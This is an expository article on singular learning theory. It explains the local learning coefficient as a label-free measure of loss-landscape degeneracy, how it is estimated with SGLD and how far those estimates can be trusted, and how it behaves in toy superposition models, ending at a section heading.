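# Loss-landscape degeneracy and developmental stages as label-free signals of structure in neural networks

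## What loss-landscape degeneracy is and how the local learning coefficient measures it

Loss-landscape degeneracy means that a neural network's parameters can change in some directions without changing the loss, or while changing it unusually slowly. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT) uses this property to describe Bayesian learning in models whose parameters the data do not fully determine. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how degenerate a model is. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) adapts this quantity to a single trained network and proposes a way to estimate it for networks of modern size. Researchers now track the local learning coefficient (LLC) during training and treat a rise or fall as a sign that the network may have reorganised internally.

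The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. Barez, Wu and colleagues note in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Two networks can reach the same loss through different internal computations and then behave differently on inputs unlike their training data. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a video-game agent that trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right, which looked the same as learning to reach the coin until the coin was moved. Tests that resemble the training data cannot reveal such a difference, which is one reason to look for signals inside the network.

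### Parameters, loss and checkpoints

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Small research models have thousands, and the largest systems have trillions. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that might come next.

The loss is a number that scores a network's outputs on a body of data, with lower values for better predictions. For a language model, it is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is 0.69; if the probability was one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Training usually uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change in the parameters that lowers the loss fastest. This takes many thousands of steps, each normally using a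 small random batch of data. Engineers save copies of the parameters along the way, called checkpoints, which let researchers examine the network as it was at those points in training.

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters. With two parameters, one can draw it as a relief map, where the parameters give the position and the loss gives the height. A network with a million parameters has a landscape with a million independent directions. Near a low point, the loss can rise like the side of a bowl in some directions, while in others it stays level or rises so slowly that it looks level from close up.

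### Why neural networks are singular models

Classical statistics assumes that the loss near its minimum is shaped like a bowl, curving upward in every direction. Watanabe calls a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and if the predictions change at a nonzero rate in every parameter direction, as measured by the Fisher information matrix. A model that breaks either condition is singular.

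Suppose a network has only two parameters, a and b, and multiplies its input x by both, so that its output is abx. If the correct answer is 6x, every point on the curve ab = 6 is a perfect solution, including (2, 3), (1, 6) and (12, ½), and moving along the curve doesn't change the loss. If the correct answer is zero, the perfect solutions are the points where a = 0 or b = 0, which form two lines that cross at the origin. The geometry of the best solutions therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

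Larger networks have more freedoms of the same kinds. In many architectures, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists symmetries, redundant parameters and this kind of scaling as the usual reasons deep networks are singular. Levine adds a case that depends on what the network has learned. When all the weights out of a neuron are zero, the weights into it can take any values without affecting the output.

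The difference between these cases matters when degeneracy is used as a signal. Some freedom comes with the architecture and is present nearly everywhere in the landscape, so it contributes a fixed amount and gives no information about training. For networks built from polynomials, Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proved that at suitably well-behaved points the learning coefficient is exactly half the difference between the number of parameters and the dimension of the architecture's symmetries. The freedom of an unused neuron, by contrast, disappears when the network starts using that neuron during training. Researchers measure degeneracy at successive checkpoints in the hope of detecting changes of this second kind.

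### The volume law

The LLC measures degeneracy by asking how much room there is near a solution. Take a set of parameters w₀ at a local minimum of the loss, and a small ball around it in which no other point has a lower loss. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too. Watanabe's theory gives the form of this decline when ε is small:

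V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. The whole number m, called the multiplicity, controls a slower logarithmic correction that vanishes when m = 1. The loss here is the population loss, the average over the data distribution, so the same parameters can have different LLCs for different data distributions.

A small λ means that the low-loss volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many neighbouring settings do almost as well as w₀. Cutting the tolerance to a sixteenth of its value leaves a sixteenth of the low-loss volume around a solution with an LLC of 1, but half the volume around one with an LLC of ¼. In terms of information, Lau and colleagues describe the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. Halving the tolerance leaves a fraction 2^(−λ) of the volume, and specifying that fraction takes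 λ bits.

In a regular model with d parameters, the low-loss region is an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε. Its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), and the LLC is d/2. The LLC thus resembles a parameter count in which each fully used direction contributes one half. In a singular model, the LLC is less than d/2, often much less.

### Small examples, and what curvature misses

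Four losses simple enough to work out by hand show how the exponent behaves. Each has a minimum value of zero at the origin.

For the loss u² + v², the points with loss at most ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so the LLC is 1, the maximum for two parameters.

The loss (u + v)² depends only on the sum of the parameters, so it does not change when u increases and v decreases by the same amount. The low-loss region is a diagonal strip whose width is proportional to √ε and whose length does not depend on ε. Its area shrinks like ε^(1/2), so the LLC is ½.

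For the one-parameter loss u⁴, the region is the interval from −ε^(1/4) to ε^(1/4), and the LLC is ¼. The parameter affects the loss so weakly near zero that it contributes half as much to the LLC as an ordinary parameter.

When the correct answer is zero, the two-parameter network above has loss u²v². Levine works through this case on the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1. The loss is at most ε where |uv| ≤ √ε, which is a cross-shaped region along both axes. Integration gives its area as 2√ε · (2 + log 1/ε). The exponent of ε is ½ and there is one logarithm, so the LLC is ½ with multiplicity 2. At a tolerance of ε = 0.0001, the cross has an area of about 0.22, compared with about 0.04 for the strip of (u + v)² and about 0.0003 for the disc of u² + v².

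The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, shows how sharply the loss bends in each direction. A shortcut for estimating the LLC would be to count the directions in which the loss bends and add one half for each. The table compares this estimate with the true LLC and adds two losses from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

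| Loss near the origin | Directions with zero curvature | Half the number of curved directions | LLC | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 0 of 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (u + v)² | 1 of 2 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| u⁴ | 1 of 1 | 0 | ¼ | 1 |
| u⁴ + v⁴ | 2 of 2 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| u²v² | 2 of 2 | 0 | ½ | 2 |
| u²v⁴ | 2 of 2 | 0 | ¼ | 1 |

The count is right for the bowl and the strip, but it is zero for the other four losses, as if the parameters had no effect. It is therefore the same for u⁴ + v⁴ and u²v⁴, although the second has half the LLC of the first. The Hessian captures only second-order behavior, and these four losses differ only in their higher-order terms.

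Curvature still bounds the LLC, as Bushnaq (2024) proved in *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*. The LLC is at least half the number of curved directions, and at most that half plus a quarter of the number of directions with zero curvature. Every row of the table fits these bounds. The range widens as the number of flat directions grows. In a network with a million parameters and 100,000 curved directions, the LLC could be anywhere from 50,000 to 275,000.

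The size of the curvature does not affect the LLC. The loss 100u² + 100v² describes a much narrower bowl than u² + v², yet both have an LLC of 1, since the steeper sides change only the constant c. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin. More generally, Lau and colleagues show that any smooth and reversible change of coordinates leaves the LLC unchanged, so two ways of writing down the same network have the same value. Some older measures of flatness based on the Hessian lack this advantage, because rescaling a network's weights can change them even when the network still computes exactly the same function.

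### What kind of complexity this is

Researchers often call a solution with a low LLC simple and one with a high LLC complex. As Lau and colleagues explain in reply to a critic, Joar Skalse, these words describe how precisely one must set a particular model's parameters to obtain the solution, not how complicated the solution would look to a programmer.

Their illustration is a model with one parameter w that blends two functions, with weight w⁸ on the identity function and 1 − w⁸ on a random lookup table. Near w = 0, changing w barely affects the output because w⁸ is tiny, and the lookup table gets an LLC of 1/16. Near w = 1, small changes in w have a much larger effect, and the identity function gets an LLC of ½. The lookup table is therefore the simpler solution by this measure, although the identity function is simpler by any ordinary description. Lau and colleagues regard the example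 as contrived. They conjecture that the two senses of complexity may agree more closely in real networks, whose parameters work more like program code than like a dial between ready-made functions. Levine also leaves open whether a small LLC favours mechanisms that people can read.

### Free energy and the critical sample size

The LLC would be a geometric curiosity if it did not also govern learning. In Bayesian learning, its role is a theorem. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one set of parameters. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible settings, and reweights each setting according to how well it predicts the n examples in the data. The result is the posterior. The share of the posterior that falls in a region of parameter space depends on the region's free energy,

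F = −log ∫ exp(−n · L(w)) · φ(w) dw

where L is the average loss on the n examples, φ is the prior, and the integral runs over the region. The lower the free energy, the larger the share. Watanabe's free energy formula says that for large n

F ≈ n · L(w₀) + λ · log n − (m − 1) · log log n

up to a remainder that stays bounded in probability, where w₀ is the best point in the region and λ and m are its LLC and multiplicity.

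The logarithm comes from the volume law. Each setting's weight is divided by the exponential of n times its excess loss over the minimum, so settings with an excess loss much greater than 1/n contribute little. The total weight is therefore roughly the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). The negative logarithm of this volume gives the second and third terms of the formula. In a regular model λ is d/2, and the formula reduces to the familiar statistical penalty of half of log n per parameter.

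The first two terms favour different solutions when one solution fits better and another is more degenerate. If two solutions fit equally well, their free energies differ by the difference in LLC times log n, and the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking* and *Patterning* (2026) both stress. If the fit differs, the amount of data matters, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n. The posterior can therefore favour the more degenerate solution when data are scarce and a solution with slightly lower loss when data are plentiful.

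Suppose one region of parameter space contains a simple solution with loss 0.10 and LLC 5, and another contains a complex one with loss 0.09 and LLC 20. Without the lower-order terms, their free energies are 0.10n + 5 log n and 0.09n + 20 log n. The sudden change occurs where these are equal, when 0.01n = 15 log n, near n = 14,360.

| Examples n | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
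|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 |
| 13,000 | 1,347.4 | 1,359.5 |
| 14,360 | 1,483.9 | 1,483.8 |
| 16,000 | 1,648.4 | 1,633.6 |
| 50,000 | 5,054.1 | 4,716.4 |

The posterior odds between the two regions are the exponential of the gap in free energy. At 13,000 examples the gap is about 12, so the odds favor the simple solution by more than 100,000 to one. At 16,000 examples they favor the complex solution by more than two million to one. Nearly all of the posterior has moved to a different part of parameter space, although the dataset has grown by less than a quarter and neither solution has changed.

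Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this process internal model selection, because it compares regions within one model as statisticians usually compare separate models. The value of n at which two regions change places is the critical sample size, and the Bayesian posterior's jump from one region to the other is a phase transition. Such jumps generally lead to lower loss and higher LLC. The region the posterior favors with more data must have lower loss, because the loss term eventually dominates. The region it favored before must have had something to offset its higher loss, usually a lower LLC.

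The formula also implies that if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the expected error of its Bayesian prediction on new data, measured as divergence from the truth, is λ/n to leading order. A more degenerate model therefore predicts better from the same amount of data.

The formula describes the limit of large n, but a critical sample size is finite, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theory alone may not settle whether the approximation holds at a given n. The neglected terms can also move the crossing. In the worked case, a constant of 5 in favour of the simple solution would delay it by about 560 examples. The proof also assumes a smooth, analytic loss and restricts how much the loss varies from one example to another, and Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable that restriction is for real data.

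The largest gap is between Bayesian learning and ordinary training. A posterior spreads over the whole landscape and changes with the number of examples, while gradient descent moves a single set of parameters from step to step. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometry also predicts which solutions gradient descent finds. The theory defines the LLC and motivates measuring it in real networks, but the claim that changes in the LLC mark stages of training needs its own empirical evidence.

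### What "label-free" means

The LLC is a label-free signal in that measuring it requires the network, its loss and some data, but no prior list of features, concepts or circuits. Researchers estimate it by running a noisy sampler near the current parameters and recording how much the loss rises. The training data can still have labels. For example, an image classifier's loss depends on the labels people gave its training pictures, but its LLC is label-free because nobody has labelled anything inside the network.

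Most other ways of looking inside a network require more from researchers. A probe, for example, is a simple function, usually linear, that researchers train to read some quantity from the network's activations, the values the network computes while processing an input. To build a probe for grammatical number, they must first decide to look for grammatical number and collect sentences marked as singular or plural. The probe can then find only that concept. Levine points out that even a successful probe may have picked up a mere correlation. To learn whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

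Sparse autoencoders come closer to working without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The concepts don't have to be supplied in advance, but someone must inspect and name the dictionary entries afterwards. The method also assumes that the network represents what it has learned as sparse combinations of fixed directions. Levine asks whether the dictionary recovers features the network uses or imposes a coordinate system that merely makes the activations easier to describe. Existing theorems guarantee recovery only under conditions that real activations violate, because features in real data tend to occur together.

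The nearest alternative to the LLC for following a network through training is a progress measure, a number computed from the network's internals that changes gradually while a mechanism forms. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually work out the mechanism in the finished network, derive a quantity that tracks it, and then evaluate that quantity at earlier checkpoints. The best-known case is a small network that learns modular addition, in which sums wrap around like hours on a clock. After finding that the network used trigonometric identities, researchers could show that this mechanism grew steadily during a long period when accuracy on new sums did not improve. A progress measure gives more information about its mechanism than the LLC can, but researchers can construct one only for a mechanism they already understand.

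Like the LLC, the loss curve is label-free and avoids these requirements. A large enough reorganisation appears in it as a bump, but Barez and colleagues say most are too small to show up, and warn that a smooth curve is not evidence that nothing happened. They also describe a method, POLCA, that breaks the loss down by training example and groups the examples whose losses fall at similar times. This reveals abrupt learning that the total loss hides. The case for the LLC therefore depends on it showing changes that these signals, which take less compute, miss.

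The measurement also requires people to choose the data on which to evaluate the loss, the checkpoints to compare and the settings of the sampler, but they can postpone choosing what to look for.

A change in the LLC does not identify what changed in the network, because very different geometries can have the same coefficient. For example, (u + v)², which is quadratic in one direction and constant in another, has the same LLC as u⁴ + v⁴, which is quartic in both. A rise during training might come from one large new mechanism or from several small ones, and a network that gained one structure while losing another of equal complexity could show no change. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland, who directs the research organisation Timaeus, told Filan how researchers followed up LLC measurements suggesting that information was moving from one layer to another in a small language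 model. They switched off components to see which others depended on them, and read examples of the text where the model's predictions worsened most.

Barez and colleagues judge that the evidence for the LLC is largely retrospective and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition. Researchers have mostly detected transitions in finished training runs and matched them to developments they already knew about.

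## Estimating the coefficient in a trained network, and how far the estimates can be trusted

The LLC is defined using the volume of low-loss parameters as the tolerance goes to zero, which nobody can measure directly in a space with millions of dimensions. An exact algebraic calculation is possible in principle but impractical for most networks. Lau and colleagues therefore proposed a statistical estimate based on the average rise in loss when a noisy sampler moves the parameters near a checkpoint.

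### The estimator step by step

The estimator comes from rearranging the free energy formula. Subtracting n · L(w*) from the free energy near a solution w* and dividing by log n would give roughly λ. The free energy is itself an intractable integral, but Watanabe found a substitute. Multiplying the loss in the posterior by a number β, the inverse temperature, weakens the influence of the data. Watanabe proved that when β = 1/log n, the average of n · L over this weakened posterior has the same leading terms as the free energy. Putting the average in place of the free energy gives

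λ̂ = nβ · (average of L over nearby parameters − L(w*))

To keep the parameters nearby, Lau and colleagues add a penalty on distance from the checkpoint. This gives the localized posterior,

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · |w − w*|²)

where γ is the localization strength. They draw from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that adds noise to gradient steps. The procedure is as follows.

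1. Choose a checkpoint w* and compute its loss.
2. Starting from w*, take a random batch of data, then record the loss on it and compute the gradient.
3. Change the parameters by Δw = (ε/2) · [−nβ · ∇L(w) + γ · (w* − w)] + noise, where ε is the step size and the noise has variance ε in every direction.
4. Repeat with new batches for hundreds or thousands of steps.
5. Discard the early losses, average the rest, subtract L(w*) and multiply by nβ.

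In each update, the gradient moves the parameters toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise pushes them in random directions. An update takes about as much compute as a training step. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single estimate for the largest model in the study, with 6.9 billion parameters, took about three and a half hours on one high-end GPU.

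### Two cases by hand

The formula returns the right exponent in a simple example with one parameter. If the loss is w², the checkpoint is at w = 0 and there is no localization, the posterior is proportional to exp(−t · w²), where t = nβ. This is a bell curve with variance 1/(2t). The average loss equals this variance and the loss at the checkpoint is zero, so the estimate is t · 1/(2t) = ½.

For the loss w⁴ the posterior is no longer a bell curve, but integration by parts gives

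∫ exp(−t · w⁴) dw = 4t · ∫ w⁴ · exp(−t · w⁴) dw

Dividing both sides by the integral on the left shows that 4t times the average of w⁴ is 1. The estimate, t times the average, is therefore ¼. Both estimates match the LLCs of these losses, and neither depends on t.

The same thing happens whenever the volume law holds with multiplicity 1. The volume of parameters with excess loss near x is then proportional to x^(λ−1), and the posterior multiplies it by exp(−t · x). The excess loss therefore follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/t.

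### What the settings do

In a real network the estimate depends on several settings, and a poor choice of any of them can spoil it.

Sample size and inverse temperature act mainly through their product nβ, which sets how far above the checkpoint's loss the sampler goes. If nβ is too small, the sampler spends its time at parameters with much higher loss, where the geometry close to the checkpoint has little influence. If nβ is too large, the sampler needs tiny steps, and any error in the checkpoint's loss is multiplied by nβ in the estimate. At nβ = 10,000, an error of 0.001 in that loss changes the estimate by 10.

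In theory β cancels, but Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates change with it. They studied Pythia, a public family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text in the same order. Watanabe's value of β was too small for stable estimation in their setting, so they fixed nβ at 30. By the formula, an estimate of 100 at this setting means the sampled parameters had an average loss 3.3 higher than the checkpoint's. For a language model, that cuts the typical probability of the right token by a factor of 28. These samples are much worse models than the one under study, and in an analysis of bracket matching in Pythia-1B, samplers did leave the region where the network keeps its predictions.

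Choosing the localization strength γ involves a similar compromise. If γ is too small, the sampler can drift to a different region with lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. If γ is too large, the penalty outweighs the loss and the samples reflect the penalty's shape. For the loss w², including the penalty changes the estimate from ½ to nβ/(2nβ + γ). This is 0.498 when nβ = 100 and γ = 1, but only 0.083 with the values for Pythia, nβ = 30 and γ = 300. The steeper loss 100w² has the same LLC but would still give 0.476 at the Pythia values, so a strongly localized estimate depends on how steep the landscape is. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10.

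They regard step size as the most important setting. If the steps are too small, the sampler has not spread out by the end of the run, and the estimate is too low. Steps that are too large inflate the estimate and eventually make the numbers overflow. Cai (2026) calculated this inflation exactly for the loss w² in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*. Without localization, the estimate is 1/(2(1 − a)), where a is half the step size times nβ. It is 0.526 at a = 0.05 and 0.556 at a = 0.1, and grows without limit as a approaches 1.

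Lau and colleagues suggest checking the step size with an acceptance probability borrowed from a related sampling method, which falls when numerical error is high. They aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. In their appendix, they advise increasing the step size when the average is below this range, but this is apparently a mistake, since larger steps cause more error. Larger models generally need smaller steps and therefore more of them. In their tests, the step size fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for networks with about 1,000 parameters to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for those with 100 million, while the number of steps rose from 10,000 to 50,000.

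The run also has to be long enough for the recorded loss to level off after its initial climb, because only the level part belongs in the average. If the loss is still rising, even slowly, the estimate can be much too low. In their main experiments, Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90 percent of each run.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The theory behind the estimator assumes that the checkpoint is a local minimum of the loss. This assumption usually fails during training, when researchers most want to use the estimator. If gradient descent is still making progress at a checkpoint, the sampler can also move to points with lower loss than the checkpoint. The estimate can then be negative, which is impossible for the true LLC.

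Cai calculated the estimate for the extreme case of a linear loss with gradient g. It is −(nβ)² · |g|²/γ, which depends on the steepness of the slope and on the sampler's settings. Cai also trained five small networks to recognise handwritten digits. After one pass through the training data (an epoch), the standard estimate averaged −3,161, and the average became positive only between epochs 8 and 9.

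λ can also be estimated from the variance of the sampled losses. The gamma distribution of excess losses has variance λ/t², so multiplying the sampled variance by t² gives λ. This does not require the checkpoint's loss, because subtracting a constant from every loss does not change the variance. Toru Imai proposed an estimator of this kind in 2019.

In practice, researchers measure the loss on small batches, so it varies even when the parameters stay the same. Multiplying by t² magnifies this noise. Cai corrects for it by measuring the loss several times at each set of parameters, using independent batches, then estimating the noise from the spread and subtracting it. In a simulation with the loss w², the uncorrected variance gave 6.83 and the corrected one 0.58, against a target of 0.55 at that step size. For u²v², the correction lowered the estimate from 6.68 to 0.43. The LLC there is ½,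 but the logarithmic term in the volume law lowers the expected value at that temperature to about 0.42.

The correction removes noise from the loss measurements but not from the batch gradients that drive the sampler, and that remaining noise can still distort where the sampler goes. The simulations used exact gradients, so they did not test this source of error. The digit networks used batch gradients, and the averages over the five networks were as follows.

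| Epoch | Standard estimate | Uncorrected variance | Corrected variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Between epochs 40 and 100, the uncorrected variance fell in all five networks while the corrected variance rose, so measurement noise had hidden a change of direction. But the standard estimate and the corrected variance moved in opposite directions during the first 40 epochs. Slopes in the loss probably explain much of this disagreement, because on a plain slope the variance estimate has the same size as the standard one but the opposite sign. The late rise in the corrected variance also disappeared when Cai removed the linear part of the loss. Cai therefore treats the measurement as a diagnostic that depends on the localization setting, not as an estimate of the LLC.

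### Order and size

Defenders of the method often argue that the order of the estimates matters more than their size. Lau and colleagues make a version of this argument about ResNet18, an image classifier whose true LLC is unknown. They keep the sampler's settings fixed, change one feature of training at a time, and compare the models' relative estimates. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most of the runs. A complexity measure should behave this way, because all three changes are thought to push training toward simpler solutions.

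The defence works if the estimator's bias doesn't differ enough between the points being compared to change their order. Testing this requires networks with known LLCs, and there are few. For example, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives general upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer. These bounds match known values when there is one input but can exceed them when there are more.

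The main test case is the deep linear network, whose layers only multiply their input by matrices. A single matrix could do the same job, but the many layers give the network a complicated set of equivalent solutions. Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for its learning coefficient in 2024. Lau and colleagues compared their estimates with this formula in more than 500 random networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement at all sizes. The estimates stayed accurate when they used solutions found by training instead of known perfect ones.

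The formula used in that comparison gives the lowest LLC among all the perfect solutions, but the solution under test might have a higher one. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem by constructing solutions whose LLCs are known exactly, and used them to test SGLD and four related samplers. Some were typical solutions in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, and others were the most degenerate solutions in networks of up to 100 million.

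Every sampler had some step size at which its average error was near zero, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step for each parameter, one using the size of recent gradients and the other a related method with momentum, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They also put a larger proportion of pairs of networks in the right order, which matters most for the defence.

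Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the first of these variants, RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When its step size is too large, it returns absurdly high values or none at all. They saw the same advantage when tracking individual attention heads in a small language model, where plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong values with no obvious warning.

The bias also depended on the solution's degeneracy, with plain SGLD accurate at typical solutions but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones. If a network moved from a highly degenerate solution to a typical one, the estimates would therefore be in the right order but would overstate the increase in the LLC.

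A second set of exact values shows the same pattern more strongly. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes the LLC exactly for models with two parameters and a suitable polynomial form. The paper applies it to small networks that use the same 2 × 2 weight matrix in every layer and raise each value to a fixed power between layers. When that power is 2, the results at the all-zero solution are as follows.

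| Depth | Exact LLC | SGLD estimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

The estimates fall in the right order, but they fall by a factor of about 110, while the true value falls by a factor of 31. The study also used third and fourth powers, giving ten distinct networks with both an exact value and an estimate. SGLD puts 42 of the 45 pairs in the right order. Each of the three misordered pairs combines networks with different powers. For example, two networks with exact LLCs of 0.188 and 0.150 had estimates of 0.081 and 0.093. These results support comparing networks that differ in one respect more than they support comparing different architectures.

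Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout, so better tuning might reduce these errors. A likely cause is that the sampler did not reach the edge of the flat region. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, noise alone moves a parameter only about 0.3 from its start in 10,000 steps. At depth 5 the lowest-order terms in the loss are of order 62, so the loss is still negligible at that distance. A researcher who keeps the settings fixed across a training run, as the defence requires, faces the same problem if the network's degeneracy changes a lot.

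There is also no general theorem showing that these samplers work. The standard guarantees assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that deep linear networks with more than one layer violate such assumptions, because their loss is a polynomial of degree twice the number of layers. Earlier results show that the exact-gradient version of the sampler diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the accurate local estimates as an unexplained empirical success.

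### Compressibility as an independent check

Nobody knows the true LLC of a large language model, so Urdshals and colleagues compared their estimates with a property that should vary with it. If many parameters near a solution have low loss, the solution should need less precision to store. They proved a version of this for an idealised code that first describes a model and then uses it to encode n examples. To leading order, this code is λ · log n longer than one based on the true distribution.

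They support the link to practical compression with a less formal argument. Rounding each of d parameters to a grid divides parameter space into small cells. For the loss to rise by no more than ε, a cell should be no larger than the low-loss region, whose volume is roughly ε^λ. This requires about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits per parameter, so a network with a higher LLC (λ) should need a finer grid.

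They tested this on Pythia models from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For quantization (rounding parameters to a limited number of values), they found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. They then compared this number with the estimated LLC across each model's checkpoints, and did the same for other ways of compressing or disturbing the network.

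| Method | Relation to the estimated LLC |
|---|---|
| Quantization, with the range chosen to minimise loss | Linear over selected checkpoints, with R² of at least 0.98 |
| Quantization, with the range set by the largest parameter | Less compressible at higher LLC, but a poorer linear fit |
| Factorization (replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones) | Mostly less compressible at higher LLC, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
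| Noise proportional to each parameter | Mostly less tolerant of noise at higher LLC |
| Noise of the same size for every parameter | No simple relation |
| Removing random attention heads, then retraining | Loss curves too irregular to compare |

The main result is encouraging because quantization involves no sampling and could easily have shown no relation to the estimated coefficient. But the linear fits leave out some checkpoints, and the weaker results for other methods suggest that the link depends on the compression method. Changes in the overall size of the parameters during training probably affect the tests that use equal noise.

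Training time is a further complication, because in most of the models both the estimated LLC and the number of values needed for quantization rise steadily during training. Plotting the number of values against the training step instead of the estimated LLC gives similar curves, and almost any quantity that grows steadily over the same period would also correlate with compressibility. A stronger test would compare networks that are at the same stage of training but have different estimated LLCs.

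The study offers little reason to trust the size of the estimates, which are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters. Taken literally, an LLC of 500 in the largest model would imply that less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter is enough to keep the loss within 0.5. Urdshals and colleagues call such values unrealistic. Their sampling runs had only 100 or 200 steps, compared with at least 10,000 in the tests on deep linear networks, and they used strong localization, which also tends to lower the estimate. They therefore compare checkpoints of a single model at fixed settings, hypothesizing that the effect of temperature does not confound those comparisons.

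## Two toy networks whose solutions are known: feature packing and modular addition

Two small problems let researchers compare the LLC with solutions they already understand. In the first, a network packs six features into two dimensions. Researchers can write down its solutions and calculate the exact LLCs of several. In the second, a network learns modular addition, either by memorising answers or by finding a general method. Exact LLCs are harder to obtain there, but researchers can tell which it has done from its accuracy on unseen sums.

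### Six features in two dimensions

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic introduced the toy model of superposition. It is an autoencoder, a network that passes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions by letting them overlap. Chen and colleagues studied a version whose input is six numbers, with one set to a random value between 0 and 1 and the rest set to zero. The network reduces the six numbers to two and then expands these back to six.

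The weights amount to six arrows in a plane, one for each feature. Each feature also has a bias, a constant that the network adds to its output, so there are 18 parameters in all. When feature j has the value x, output i is

ReLU(x · (W_i · W_j) + b_i)

where W_i · W_j is the dot product of two arrows, b_i is the bias, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The loss is the squared error summed over the six outputs and averaged over inputs.

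Four features fit perfectly, as arrows of length 1 at right angles, because perpendicular arrows have a dot product of zero. With more than four, some arrows must be less than 90 degrees apart, and an active feature then leaks into its neighbours' outputs. Negative biases reduce the leaks, and longer arrows compensate for the biases. In the 6-gon solution, the arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. Each arrow has length 1.32, and each bias is −0.62. A feature with value 1 then produces 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at each of its two neighbours.

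Chen and colleagues proved that several such polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a regular pentagon and the sixth has zero length and a negative bias, so the network always outputs zero for the sixth feature. That feature is active one time in six, and its square averages 1/3 when it is active, so this adds 1/18 (about 0.056) to the loss, which is four fifths of the 5-gon's total. In a variant called the 5⁺-gon, the network always outputs the sixth feature's average value, 1/12, instead of zero.

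| Solution | Loss | Free directions, out of 18 | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 4 | 7 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 1 | 8.5 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 1 | 8.5 |

At these three solutions the loss is flat in some directions and curves upward in all the others, so the LLC is half the number of curved directions. All three solutions share one flat direction, because rotating the six arrows together leaves every dot product unchanged. The 6-gon has no other flat direction, which gives it an LLC of 17/2. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow can also move. As long as it stays short and its bias stays negative, its own output remains zero and the other biases keep it from affecting the other outputs. Its two coordinates and its bias add three more flat directions. When the 5-gon becomes a 6-gon, the loss curves in those three directions too, so the LLC rises by 3/2.

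The 5⁺-gon loses the same three freedoms because its constant output requires the sixth bias to be exactly 1/12 and the sixth arrow to have zero length. Learning to output a constant therefore raises the LLC by the same amount as learning to represent a new feature.

### The posterior reaches the hexagon, but training does not

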